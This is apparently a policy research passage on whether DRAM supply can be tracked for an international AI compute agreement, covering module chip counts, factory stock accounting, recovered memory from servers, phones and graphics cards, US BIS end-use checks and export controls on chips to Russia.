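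According to TrendForce, the published specification for the 64 GB module lists two groups of chips, with each chip supplying 8 data lines. A module has 64 data lines, so each group needs eight chips for data, making 16 in total. Each must therefore hold 4 GB, or 32 gigabits. Liu gives the capacities of CXMT's DDR5 dies as 16 and 24 gigabits, and describes 32-gigabit chips as the most advanced from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Unless the specification is wrong, either the dies in this module came from one of those three companies, or Powev put two 16-gigabit dies in each package, which a company that does its own packaging could do.

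An outsider would probably have to open a chip to find out, but Powev's purchasing department could check its invoices. An agreement that gave inspectors access to module makers' purchase records could resolve cases like this one quickly, as long as the invoices lead to a memory maker and not to a trader who refuses to name a source.

### How board makers get their memory

Board makers' purchases matter most for GDDR and LPDDR. Board makers solder these chips directly onto their products, and some AI accelerators use them instead of HBM.

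On graphics cards, the supplier of the processor often supplies the memory too. NVIDIA has traditionally sold card makers such as ASUS and MSI a kit containing the GPU and its GDDR chips. According to an unconfirmed rumour in late 2025, NVIDIA was ending this arrangement because of the memory shortage, leaving card makers to find their own memory. That would push the smaller ones towards distributors and brokers.

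A kit helps an inspector because it ties the number of memory chips to the number of processors. NVIDIA knows how many of each it sent, and a card maker that asked for many spare GDDR chips would have to explain why. But the ratio varies by product. NVIDIA's RTX 5060 Ti, for example, comes in an 8 GB version with four memory chips and a 16 GB version with eight. A card maker could claim to be building the 16 GB version, build the 8 GB version and keep four chips from each kit. Someone would notice that it had sold too few 16 GB cards only by comparing its sales records with the kits it received.

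Most server boards leave the factory with empty memory sockets, and the company assembling the server adds DDR modules later. A large cloud company may buy the modules itself and have them delivered to the assembler. One exception is NVIDIA's Grace server processor, which comes with LPDDR already mounted beside it.

When a customer supplies the memory, it still owns the chips while they are in the assembler's factory, so it has good reason to ask how many went into finished machines, how many broke and how many are left. An inspector can start from these counts, because two companies with different interests have already had to agree on them. The counts offer no protection if the customer is building the hidden cluster.

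A state making its own AI processors in an undeclared plant would get no kit from NVIDIA, so it would have to order memory separately. Ordering GDDR might attract attention, because most GDDR goes into graphics cards and game consoles, which a limited number of companies make. An order for a million GDDR7 chips from a firm that buys no graphics processors would be strange. LPDDR would be safer, because phone and laptop makers buy it in enormous quantities. The state could also pay an established card maker to order GDDR for it, and the order would look normal to the memory maker.

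Board makers regularly end up with surplus memory, such as when a customer cancels an order or a new model needs faster memory. The contract usually determines who pays for the leftover parts. The owner can use them in another product, try to return them to the supplier, or sell them to a broker. A sealed reel keeps its label, so if inspectors later found it in a suspicious place, the memory maker could identify the first buyer from the lot number. The board maker's sales ledger should then show which broker bought it. Loose chips from an opened reel may have no label, and inspectors might then be unable to trace them any further.

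### Counting chips in and chips out

An inspector who can't trace individual chips might still check that a factory's totals add up. The sum is simple:

opening stock + purchases + chips from returned modules = chips in shipped modules + chips resold + scrap + closing stock

Nuclear inspectors use the same method to check whether uranium or plutonium is missing from a plant. A memory factory already has most of the figures, because it needs them to order parts and pay tax. Each module design has a parts list, so a shipment of 1,000 eight-chip modules should account for 8,000 chips.

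Suppose a factory begins the year with 2 million chips and buys 10 million more, for a total of 12 million. It ships 1.2 million modules containing 9.6 million chips, scraps 100,000 chips and has 2.3 million left at the end of the year. Ignoring returns, these also add up to 12 million. If someone secretly removed 200,000 chips, the count of closing stock would be 200,000 short, and an inspector would ask where they had gone.

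The factory could most easily explain the missing 200,000 chips by saying they were faulty. Its reported scrap would rise from 100,000 chips to 300,000, or from 1% of purchases to 3%. An inspector could compare this rate with those of other factories, but failure rates vary with what a factory buys. A factory that buys cheap chips that have had only basic testing expects to reject more of them.

Counts based on wafers are even easier to dispute. A thousand wafers with 900 CXMT-sized dies each contain 900,000 dies. If the factory reports that 85% worked when the true figure was 90%, it has 45,000 unreported working dies, enough for more than 5,600 desktop modules of 16 GB. The wafer map would give the inspector an upper limit on the number of working dies, but it cannot show how many are later damaged by cutting and packaging.

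Inspectors could close part of this gap by making factories keep their scrap until someone has counted it and watched it being destroyed. This would cost the factories money, because rejected memory often has a buyer. A chip that fails at full speed may work at a lower speed, and a die with a faulty section may still be usable at half its capacity. Factories would want to keep selling these, so inspectors would have to treat much of the scrap as another product with its own customers.

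Returned modules cause a different problem, because they can add chips to a factory's stock without a purchase invoice. Suppose customers send back 1% of the 1.2 million modules, and each has one bad chip. The factory receives 12,000 modules with 96,000 chips, and can remove and reuse the 84,000 that still work. Some brands give lifetime warranties, so the modules may have left the factory many years earlier. An honest factory that records returns as modules and forgets to convert them into chips could miscount its stock by tens of thousands of chips.

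Stockpiles make it risky to compare one year's purchases with the same year's sales. 蘇 reports that Kingston built up large stocks during 2024 and 2025 and sold heavily when prices rose in the second half of 2025. Without a physical count of the warehouse, it would be difficult to tell a stockpile from missing chips. Many factories also estimate chip use by subtracting eight chips from stock for each finished module, then correct the figure at the next count. Between counts, their stock records may differ from what is in the warehouse.

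These difficulties seem manageable at a large company with good systems, if inspectors can count the stock and visit more than once. They would be much harder to manage at dozens of small firms that buy from brokers and resell spare chips in both directions.

A dishonest factory could also make its stock count agree with its books by replacing the chips it removed. It might send 200,000 new chips to a secret customer, buy 200,000 similar chips from a broker for cash, and leave both deals out of its books. To detect this, an inspector would have to trace the purchase through the broker or notice that the chips on the shelf did not match the lots on the factory's invoices.

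The operator of a hidden cluster might not need any of these tricks. If a front company buys 20,000 server modules, the factory records an ordinary sale and every chip is accounted for. To find that sale, inspectors would need to check the customer list instead of the chip count. Some customers would be server builders, which inspectors could visit. But Kingston sold heavily through distributors and resellers in 2025, so many of its customers would already have sold the modules to someone else.

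## Memory recovered from used servers, scrapped devices and graphics cards

DRAM usually still works when its first owner has finished with it. Cloud companies replace servers after about five or six years because newer machines do more work for the same electricity, and people replace phones to get a better camera or battery. Some of the old memory is shredded, and the rest is resold, either as whole modules or as chips removed from their boards.

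### From a retired server to a new module

Suppose a company retires 1,000 servers, each with sixteen 16 GB modules of DDR4. The company probably knows exactly what it has, because its accounts list the servers by serial number and its management software can read each module's serial number from the SPD data. Accounting and tax rules generally require it to record the servers' disposal and what it received for them, but they do not require a list of the 16,000 modules inside.

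Owners keep better records of storage drives than of DRAM, because privacy law makes them responsible for any customer data left on a drive, while DRAM loses its contents without power. Reconext's *Why Memory Price Drops Don't Mean Stability* (2026), a post by a company that recovers and resells electronic parts, describes DDR memory as "not data-bearing" and rarely a compliance issue. Memory can also change hands without a sale. Tom's Hardware's *Tech enthusiast finds $12,000 stack of RAM in their garage* is about someone whose employer let them keep an old server with 1,920 GB of DDR4.

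The 1,000 servers in the example go to a refurbisher, whose purchase invoice may list only the model and quantity. The refurbisher tests the modules and sells the good ones whole if it can find a buyer. Their labels and SPD data are intact, so an inspector who had the first owner's list could recognise them anywhere. The refurbisher must keep its sales invoices for the tax authorities, but these normally give capacity and speed rather than serial numbers.

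Two other sets of rules create some records. R2, a voluntary certification scheme, requires certified recyclers to track what comes in and where it goes, though not chip by chip. Since January 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, has required the importing country's consent before electronic waste crosses a border. Its forms list the type and weight of the waste. Working modules shipped for reuse often do not count as waste.

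Server modules generally don't work in desktop computers, but their chips can. When the chips are worth more than the modules, the refurbisher removes them and replaces their solder balls. The bare boards go for scrap with their labels and SPD memory, so the serial numbers on the first owner's list can no longer be used to trace the chips.

The refurbisher then tests the chips and sorts them by type and quality, which puts chips from many owners in one batch. It may keep the test results to satisfy a customer, but no general rule seems to require a record of which servers each batch came from. A module maker mounts the chips on new boards and writes new SPD data. The production date in that data is the date of assembly, so a module dated 2026 can contain chips that Samsung made in 2018.

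Even total gigabytes can mislead an inspector at a factory that reuses chips from server modules. A typical 16 GB server module has 18 chips of 1 GB, two of them for correcting errors, while a 16 GB desktop module made from the same chips needs only 16. If nothing breaks, eight server modules (128 GB) provide enough chips for nine desktop modules (144 GB), so more memory appears to leave the factory than arrived.

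Phones leave fewer records than servers. Each phone has a number that identifies it to mobile networks, but the DRAM does not store that number, and an owner who trades in a phone does not have to report what happens to it. By the time a workshop removes the memory, the phone may have passed through a shop, a collector and a wholesaler, none of whom had any reason to record which memory chip it contained.

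### How much used memory is on the market

In mid-2023, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Prices Up or Stable; DRAM Prices Continuing to Decline* (2023) described an influx of chips from retired server modules into new memory products for PCs and consumer devices. Most were older designs from the two big South Korean makers. Three weeks later, TrendForce's *DDR4 Price Struggles as DDR5 Maintains Steady Ground in Early August* (2023) gave these chips as the main reason DDR4 was abundant on the spot market. Neither bulletin gives a quantity. The chips pushed the spot price down, but a fairly modest volume might have been enough to do so, because most DRAM is sold on contract.

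Tom's Hardware explained at the time that the business was profitable because operators were moving to servers that accept only DDR5, so large numbers of DDR4 modules were being sold cheaply enough to justify the cost of removing the chips. It expected profits to shrink as soon as used memory became more expensive. But the price of new memory then rose by far more than the cost of the labour. A 1 GB DDR4 chip cost about $0.90 on the spot market in August 2023. By April 2026, Reconext had seen the price of one type of chip rise from $2 to $17.

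Module makers were buying more reballed server chips by late 2024, and device makers later turned to recovered memory too. In January 2026 Nikkei Asia, as relayed by TrendForce, reported that some were buying old stock from company warehouses, taking the memory out of the devices and mounting it on other boards. Some of these devices may never have been used, so a rule about retired equipment might not cover memory taken from them.

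Refurbishers publish few figures. Reconext states that its plant in Penang, Malaysia, is expanding from 100,000 chips a month towards 800,000, and that it set up the initial capacity in less than six weeks. These claims come from the company's advertising, and it recovers flash storage chips as well as DRAM. If every chip were 1 GB of DDR4, a plant handling 800,000 chips a month would take about eleven days to process the memory from the 1,000 servers in the example.

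The best figures for 2026 are for phones. TrendForce estimates that 3–4% of smartphones will contain reballed memory in 2026 and 7–9% in 2027, according to Evertiq's *High DRAM prices push smartphone makers towards reballed memory* (2026). Most of it is 4 GB LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, in 4G phones that cost less than 1,299 yuan (about $190). TrendForce's *Early Purchases Lift 2026 Smartphone Production Above Expectations* (2026) forecasts production of 1.07 billion phones for the year. At 3–4%, 32 to 43 million of them would contain recovered memory, for a total of 128 to 171 million GB if each has 4 GB.

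To supply that many chips, the trade would need three to five plants with the capacity Reconext plans for Penang, or a much larger number of small workshops. The difference would matter a great deal to an inspector, but the published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

Rising memory prices give phone makers a reason to buy used chips. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the average price of LPDDR4X would rise by at least 70–75% in one quarter. Moon (2026), in *How bad is the memory crunch?*, cites the research firm Counterpoint's finding that memory makes up 54% of the component cost of a typical low-end phone, up from 20% in the third quarter of 2025. TrendForce expects reballed memory to spread to more expensive phones but remain a small share of the memory phone makers use.

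The largest server operators may be supplying less used memory to refurbishers because they are reusing it themselves. *天价内存把大厂逼成垃圾佬！拆退役服务器抠DDR4用* (黑白, 2026) cites Nikhil Cherian, a senior director at Google, who says the company now takes DDR4 modules out of its retired servers and connects them to new AI servers with adapters it designed. *Meta fights soaring hardware costs by reusing old DDR4 server memory* (Shilov, 2026) describes a custom chip that does a similar job at Meta. Memory reused this way stays with its first owner, who can still say where it is.

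Reconext wrote in April 2026 that hardly any used DDR5 was entering the second-hand market. Servers that use DDR5 went on sale in late 2022 and early 2023, so on a replacement cycle of five or six years, the first large batches should leave data centres around 2028, or perhaps later if owners delay replacement because of the shortage. People are also repairing DDR5 that they would once have thrown away. Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends two-stick $16,000 DDR5 memory kit to repair shop* describes how a technician revived a dead module by replacing its power chip. Under an agreement, an owner's report that a module had failed would therefore not be enough to remove it from the record.

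### Graphics cards as a store of GDDR

Shops and PC builders sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, most with at least 8 GB of GDDR. Together the cards form a large reserve of fast memory, but they go to private buyers, so there is usually no record of who has them after they leave the shop.

Chinese workshops have been recovering memory from graphics cards since at least 2023. That November, Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* described a factory that moved the processor and memory from the RTX 4090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, to a board suited to servers. The United States had just restricted sales of the card to China, along with NVIDIA's data-centre processors.

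Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, which relays a Financial Times report, has the only count for a particular factory. The factory processed about 1,000 cards in November 2023 and about 4,000 in December. Managers said their main customers were public enterprises and small AI laboratories that had not stocked up on proper accelerators before the restrictions. If all the December cards were RTX 4090s, which have 24 GB each, they contained 96,000 GB of GDDR, more memory than 1,000 H100s.

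Later reports show that the business has continued but give little information about its size. In 2025, TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* described a video of an automated production line working on the RTX 5090, the RTX 4090's successor, which has 32 GB of GDDR7. The article gives no count to support the "thousands" in its headline. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) covers footage from October 2026 showing dozens of cards on workbenches, including expensive ASUS models and some made by NVIDIA itself. The finished cards were for AI servers.

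Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a short summary of a Tom's Hardware report, relays a much higher estimate of thousands of cards a day and warns that it rests on leaked footage. Footage of one or a few factories can't support a national total, so the estimate is too weak to build a verification plan on. At 2,000 a day, the workshops would use 730,000 cards a year, which would cost about $3.7 billion at $5,000 each. AI companies do spend such sums, so the cost alone doesn't rule the estimate out.

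Prices are better evidence of demand, though gamers and legitimate AI users also contribute to that demand. The RTX 5090 went on sale in 2025 at $1,999. By mid-September 2026 the cheapest US listings were above $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand*, reported a price above $8,000 a few weeks later and a rumour that NVIDIA was ending production. If the rumour is true, the stock of these cards has stopped growing, and workshops will have to compete with gamers for existing cards.

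Conversion moves a graphics card's processor and memory to a different board, so they are no longer tied to the serial number in the card maker's warranty records. Tom's Hardware reported in 2023 that the factories sold the bare boards and coolers second-hand. TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon* (2026) describes a buyer in the United States who paid $4,193 for a used card that arrived with neither a processor nor a circuit board. Nobody has traced the missing parts, and they may have no connection to China, but an inspector counting cards by their outside labels would still have included this one.

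The processor and the memory usually move together, though. If inspectors could identify the processor itself, and an agreement covered gaming cards, following the processor would also lead them to the memory. The two are separated when one of them fails, since a card with a burnt-out processor can still have a full set of working memory. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation across Asia by a hardware review channel, found independent repair shops in China salvaging valuable chips from dead boards.

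Some converted cards also need more memory than the originals had. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that Chinese data centres with idle capacity were selling 48 GB versions of a card that normally has 24 GB, for roughly $2,700 to $5,500. Each one needs 24 memory chips instead of 12. A workshop that built 1,000 of them entirely from recovered parts would have to strip 2,000 cards, and would be left with 1,000 processors and no memory for them. It would do better to strip 1,000 cards and buy the other 12,000 chips. An inspector could look for such purchases, because few small firms need thousands of GDDR chips.

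Larger upgrades would depend even more on new chips. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* describes a listing for less than $4,000, and Gerke questions its price and specifications in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*. The doubts seem justified, because an ordinary RTX 5090 has 16 chips of 2 GB, and doubling that number gives only 64 GB. Reaching 96 GB would take 32 of the newer 3 GB chips, which a workshop could not get from other RTX 5090s.

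### Whether recovered memory would do for a cluster

A recovered chip can perform as well as a new one, but it is hard to know how long it will last, according to an engineer at a South Korean packaging and testing company whom Moon interviewed. The heat needed to remove a chip can cause tiny cracks or damage its internal connections, and the seller may know little about how it was used. "The problem is that you don't know what it's been through," the engineer said. TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq, says reballed parts are also harder to source and less consistent, and that phone makers who use them risk higher warranty costs and reputational damage.

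The operator of a hidden cluster wouldn't face warranty claims, but would have to deal with the failures. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators with 48 memory chips each would lose about one chip a week if one new chip in a thousand failed each year, and more than one a day if recovered chips failed ten times as often. These rates are only illustrations. Developers already save their progress regularly during long training runs because hardware fails, so each failure would mean losing some hours of work and replacing a part. A government could also buy twice as many chips as it needed, test them hard and discard the worst. Poor reliability would make the cluster more expensive to run, but probably wouldn't prevent the operator from running it.

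The type of memory is a stricter limit, because each processor works only with the types its designers chose. The RTX 4090 has GDDR6X memory, a variant that only NVIDIA's processors use. A state that makes its own processors could use GDDR6X only if it had copied NVIDIA's memory interface. Standard GDDR6 and GDDR7 would be more useful, because a chip designer can plan for them from the start.

LPDDR4X, the memory in old phones, is slow, but at least one accelerator uses it. Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo, a card for running trained models, has up to 96 GB of it, as much as 24 of the 4 GB chips now going into cheap phones. Its memory bandwidth is 408 GB per second, about an eighth of an H100's. The recovered chips in 2026's phones would be enough for more than a million such cards, so a builder would run out of processors long before running out of memory. It is unclear whether anyone could train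 a large model on such slow hardware at a tolerable cost.

DDR4 is the easiest recovered memory to use, because it can go into the servers that house the accelerators. Google's and Meta's adapters show that it is good enough for at least some new servers. Someone building a hidden cluster would not need such adapters, because NVIDIA's own servers for the A100, the H100's predecessor, use DDR4, as do many ordinary servers that accept accelerator cards. The builder could buy these servers second-hand with the memory already installed, without dealing with a chip recycler.

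### Records that end at the first sale

An agreement might require memory makers to register the first buyer of every chip. For a recovered chip, that entry could be accurate but useless. It might show that SK hynix sold the chip to a cloud company years earlier, when the chip is now in a hidden cluster. Chips sold before the agreement took effect would not be in the register at all, and they would make up almost all recovered memory for the first several years.

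Inspectors would have a similar problem if they looked for a surplus by comparing a country's purchases of new memory with the needs of its known factories and data centres. Recovered chips add to the supply without adding to production or to purchases of new memory, so a cluster built from them would not show up as a surplus.

Registering disposals would deal with part of this. A few cloud companies own very large numbers of servers and already know which modules are in them. Whenever they sold servers or modules, they could report the modules' serial numbers and the buyer, which would bring older chips into the record for the first time. Refurbishers could then report which modules they had dismantled and who bought the chips. They could no longer trace individual chips once they mixed batches, but inspectors might not need them to. For example, it would help inspectors to know that 300,000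 chips from a dozen fleets had gone to five buyers, one of which made no products that use memory.

Scrapped modules would need certificates of destruction, as AI chips would under the draft treaty, but these are reliable only if the recycler is honest. In a lawsuit filed in 2020, Apple alleged that a Canadian recycler had resold about 100,000 devices it was supposed to destroy. The recycler blamed employees acting on their own. Apple could tell that many of the devices were still in use because they had connected to mobile networks, which identify each device. A DRAM chip sends no data to its manufacturer, so a memory company could not have detected the resale this way.

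A disposal register would cover some types of memory better than others. It would suit used DDR4 and, later, DDR5, because servers are the main bulk source of both. But small fleets belonging to banks, universities and hospitals would probably fall below any reporting threshold, and a buyer could collect memory from hundreds of them. The register would also miss the 128 million GB of phone memory, which is as much as 500,000 servers like those in the example contain. It would miss GDDR too, because most of it belongs to people with gaming computers, and no government is likely to ask them for disposal reports.

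Reconext's account suggests that recovery doesn't need large plants that take a long time to build, which would make registering the refurbishers as well less useful. The six weeks in its account is less than half the draft treaty's 90-day interval between register updates, so a plant could open, process a large batch and close before the next update. Reconext also offers to install recovery equipment in its clients' own buildings, where a client could move chips from its old machines into new ones without selling anything or sending anything out.

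A government could also recover memory from the retired servers of its own ministries and state companies. No buyer or outside refurbisher would be involved, and the government itself would be responsible for reporting the disposal.

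## Government end-use checks, and what happened with chips for Russia

Companies hold nearly all the records described so far, and a government that reuses memory from its own servers may never have to show anyone a record. An outsider who wants to know where the memory went would have to check in person. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this for exports with both civilian and military uses by sending officials to visit foreign buyers. The memory makers do not seem to have made such visits in their 2026 inquiries.

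The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, an official visits a proposed buyer before BIS decides whether to allow the export, to find out whether the company is what it claims to be. In a post-shipment verification, the official visits after delivery and asks to see the goods. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for the year to September 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, of which only 54 were pre-license checks. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it must have decided nearly all of them without a pre-license check.

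### How a check works

Suppose a US company has shipped twenty servers to a firm in Singapore. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how the bureau (BIS) would check on them. An export compliance specialist at BIS picks out the shipment while searching export records, licence files and intelligence reports for signs of risk. Once a supervisor approves the check, the specialist asks the exporter for the invoice, the shipping papers and a description of the servers. BIS notifies the firm or its government, and an export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, arranges a visit.

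At the firm, the officer must establish whether the company is genuine, whether it received the goods, and whether it has since used them up or re-exported them, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The officer then writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor at BIS makes the final decision. The last column of the table gives the results of checks that BIS classed as mainly about Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

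| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS should do next | Russia and Belarus checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer has the goods and is following the rules | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavourable | Signs of a violation, such as a different user or location | Put the buyer on a watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused or had vanished | Put the buyer on the watch list and consider the public Unverified List | 94 |

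BIS staff look harder at a company's future licence applications if it is on the watch list. The Unverified List is a public warning to exporters and restricts what they can send to a listed company. The Entity List is for serious cases, and exporters generally need a licence to send a company on it anything subject to US export controls.

Specialists choose shipments that look risky rather than a random sample, which is a sensible way to use a small staff. BIS told the Senate investigators that about a quarter of checks end in an unfavourable or unverified rating. Because the checks target risky shipments, that figure can't show how common diversion is across all US exports.

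Distance limits the visits too. In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries, who also covered some neighbouring countries. For countries outside their areas, two agents flew from the United States and did 25 to 30 checks in a week. BIS could afford to send agents to each of these countries only every two or three years.

An inspector would learn less about memory than about servers from a visit. The officer in Singapore could open a few of the twenty machines and count the modules, but the firm could remove and sell them the next day. An inspector who returned later would still find the servers, perhaps with smaller modules in the same sockets.

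### Why most ordinary DRAM never comes up for a check

BIS specialists mostly search records of goods leaving the United States. Samsung and SK hynix make their DRAM in South Korea and China, and Micron makes much of its own in Taiwan and Japan. When Samsung sends a reel of DDR5 from Korea to a distributor in Hong Kong, the shipment does not appear in US export records.

US law covers some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. BIS has used this power against particular buyers, such as the Chinese company Huawei, and particular destinations, such as Russia, but not to control ordinary DRAM going to ordinary customers.

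Even DRAM shipped from the United States seldom needs a licence. It generally falls under EAR99, a catch-all category for less sensitive goods, which exporters can send to most countries without a licence as long as the buyer and the use are not prohibited. BIS can check shipments that needed no licence, and its yearly guidance to specialists covers them, but the guidance gives priority to sensitive technology and worrying destinations. A specialist with a few hundred visits to assign would need a strong reason, probably from an intelligence report, to use one to check a reel of DDR4.

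The penalties also work better for licensed goods. A company on the watch list faces extra scrutiny when an exporter applies for a licence to supply it. If the company buys only memory that needs no licence, it may never notice that it is on the list.

The main exception is memory inside a product that BIS controls. An officer who visits a buyer of AI servers is in effect also checking on the DDR modules in them. An international agreement would most need to track ordinary DRAM because inspectors might miss some of the processors. These visits help least in that case, because the officer finds the memory only by finding the processors first.

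### What the auditors found in 2026

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers five years of post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 shipments for a visit out of 1,786,369 exports, or about one in 10,300. The number of visits was as low as 62 in 2022 and rose to 238 in 2023. One likely reason for the rise is BIS's policy, adopted in October 2022, of restricting trade with companies whose governments prevent checks.

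The ratio of one in 10,300 understates the coverage, because the total includes everything the United States sells to China and Hong Kong. In its reply to the May audit, BIS objected to a similar comparison because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The ratio is also not the chance that BIS will visit a smuggler, since specialists pick the riskiest shipments. Still, the programme is far from broad coverage. Visiting the buyers of 1% of these exports would have taken nearly 18,000 checks, almost ten times as many as BIS completed worldwide in 2025.

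BIS also failed to finish many of its checks. Of the 642 verifications it approved for China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in its case system months or years later, and nobody had carried out 23 of those 99. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million in total, and BIS's concerns about them included possible military users or weapons of mass destruction.

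In most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS allows ten days for this when the result is favourable and five when it is not. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not opened leads for five of the checks, and for 13 it had not put Chinese companies with bad results on the watch list. BIS managers did not know about any of this until the auditors told them. Their software sends no reminders, so managers have to open each case to see whether it is overdue.

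The May audit, on Russia and Belarus, found problems earlier in the process, in how checks were chosen. The Office of Inspector General interviewed all eight specialists who chose them. They sorted through millions of export records largely by hand, using searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One looked at shipments from the previous 12 months and another went back five years. Most did not know about or use the BIS guidance on which shipments to target, and none had formally assessed the risks in their region.

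The auditors also reviewed the files of 157 checks. For 111 of them, the specialists had not put supporting documents, such as invoices or photographs, in the case system, so the supervisors rated those checks without seeing the evidence. In seven cases, the specialists could not find any documents, not even the trip report.

BIS was slow to follow up here too. It was supposed to put buyers with an unverified rating on the watch list within days. It added 26 of the 94 promptly, took between two months and two years to add 53, and had not added the other 15. One buyer, supposedly in Hong Kong, had no premises there and had not answered the officer's request. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

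BIS agreed with most of the auditors' recommendations but defended the checks. It argued that they work because almost 20% of those aimed at Russia and Belarus had ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating. That figure does support the choice of targets, since the specialists evidently found doubtful companies. But 94 of these 132 ratings were unverified, meaning that the officer could not finish the check. Only 38 of the 676 checks, or about 6%, found signs of a violation.

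BIS also blamed a lack of staff, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations agreed. The subcommittee found that exports by four large US chipmakers to Armenia, a suspected route to Russia, were almost 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in Georgia, another suspected route. The subcommittee counted 1,304 Russia-related checks worldwide in those two years, nearly twice the auditors' 676, presumably because the auditors counted only checks where Russia or Belarus was the main concern.

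An international inspectorate could avoid many of these failures with more officers and software that sends reminders. Choosing where to send the officers would be harder. BIS specialists still struggle with this, even though they can narrow their search to controlled products, suspicious destinations and companies with a bad record. Inspectors looking for diverted DRAM would have to search a trade in which nearly all buyers are legitimate and diverters order the same part numbers as everyone else.

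### Memory on the list of goods for Russia

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain and several other countries restricted exports of many ordinary electronic parts to Russia. South Korea and Taiwan also took part, so all the leading DRAM makers outside China were in participating countries. The restrictions are probably the fullest test so far of whether governments can keep ordinary chips from a determined buyer.

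The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain agreed on a list of 50 types of goods that Russia wants most for its weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) identifies them by their six-digit international customs codes. Memory chips, code 8542.32, are in Tier 1, the group of highest concern, along with processors, amplifiers and other integrated circuits. The list covers EAR99 goods as well as advanced ones, and the controls on Tiers 1 and 2 extend to many goods made outside the United States. A Samsung chip could therefore need a licence to go to Moscow even if it could go to Shenzhen without one.

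The codes are a crude tool for following DRAM. Code 8542.32 also covers flash storage chips, and it misses most memory modules, which US customs normally classifies as computer parts under code 8473.30. That code is not among the 50. Servers have a code on the list, but in a lower tier. Anyone using trade statistics to look for memory would have to combine several codes, each of which also covers many other products.

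### What the trade figures show

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) follows Russia's imports of these 50 types of goods for the KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics. The first edition came out in April. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data in 2022, and the unofficial copies that researchers used have been incomplete since 2023, so the tracker adds up what other countries report selling to Russia.

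This method leaves gaps. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of the listed goods in 2023, reports nothing at this level of detail. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024 and Thailand's in February 2025. The countries that report account for 97–98% of Russia's total imports, but they have a reason to understate their sales of sensitive goods. When the researchers compared the reports with Russian records of individual shipments, they found signs of underreporting, especially by China and Hong Kong. They conclude that their own figures undercount the evasion.

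With that caution, they find that Russia's imports of listed goods have been less than half their pre-war value for long periods, even though the war increased its need for them. Direct sales from the coalition countries almost disappeared. China's share of the supply rose from about a quarter before the war to about three-quarters now.

Before the war, most of Russia's Tier 1 chips, which include memory, came from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month. Afterwards Hong Kong became the largest source, but its sales did not make up for even the lost Dutch shipments. Risinger and colleagues think some of the chips from Hong Kong are probably Western products that traders there resell at a higher price.

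But earlier research from the same institute, which the Senate investigators cite, found that imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to pre-war levels by the end of 2023. Part of the difference may come from the data, since the institute still had fuller Russian records for that period and may have caught shipments that other countries did not report. If so, the true fall since 2022 is smaller than the tracker shows. Some of the recovery in imports may also have been temporary.

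The second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, July 2026) looks at some product codes individually. For processors and "other" integrated circuits, Hong Kong took over the trade that the coalition countries had given up, which could mean coalition-made chips were still reaching Russia by a longer route. Neither edition gives a separate figure for memory.

The tracker also can't show how a particular chip reached Russia. Coalition countries sell so many of these goods to Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates that the researchers consider it unrealistic to separate re-exports to Russia from legitimate sales, and for China they call it impossible in aggregate data. Suppose Hong Kong normally imports $5 billion of chips a month, give or take 5%. The total then moves by up to $250 million for ordinary reasons, so an extra $20 million for Russia would not stand out.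 A purchase for a hidden cluster in China would be even harder to detect, because the memory would not have to cross another border.

### What Russia paid

The controls also made goods more expensive for Russia. A study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sent to Russia rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods sent to other countries rose by 9%. In some cases Russia spent more and received less. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* gives the study's example of ball bearings, for which the value of Chinese sales to Russia rose by 76% while the volume fell by 13%, so the average price must have about doubled.

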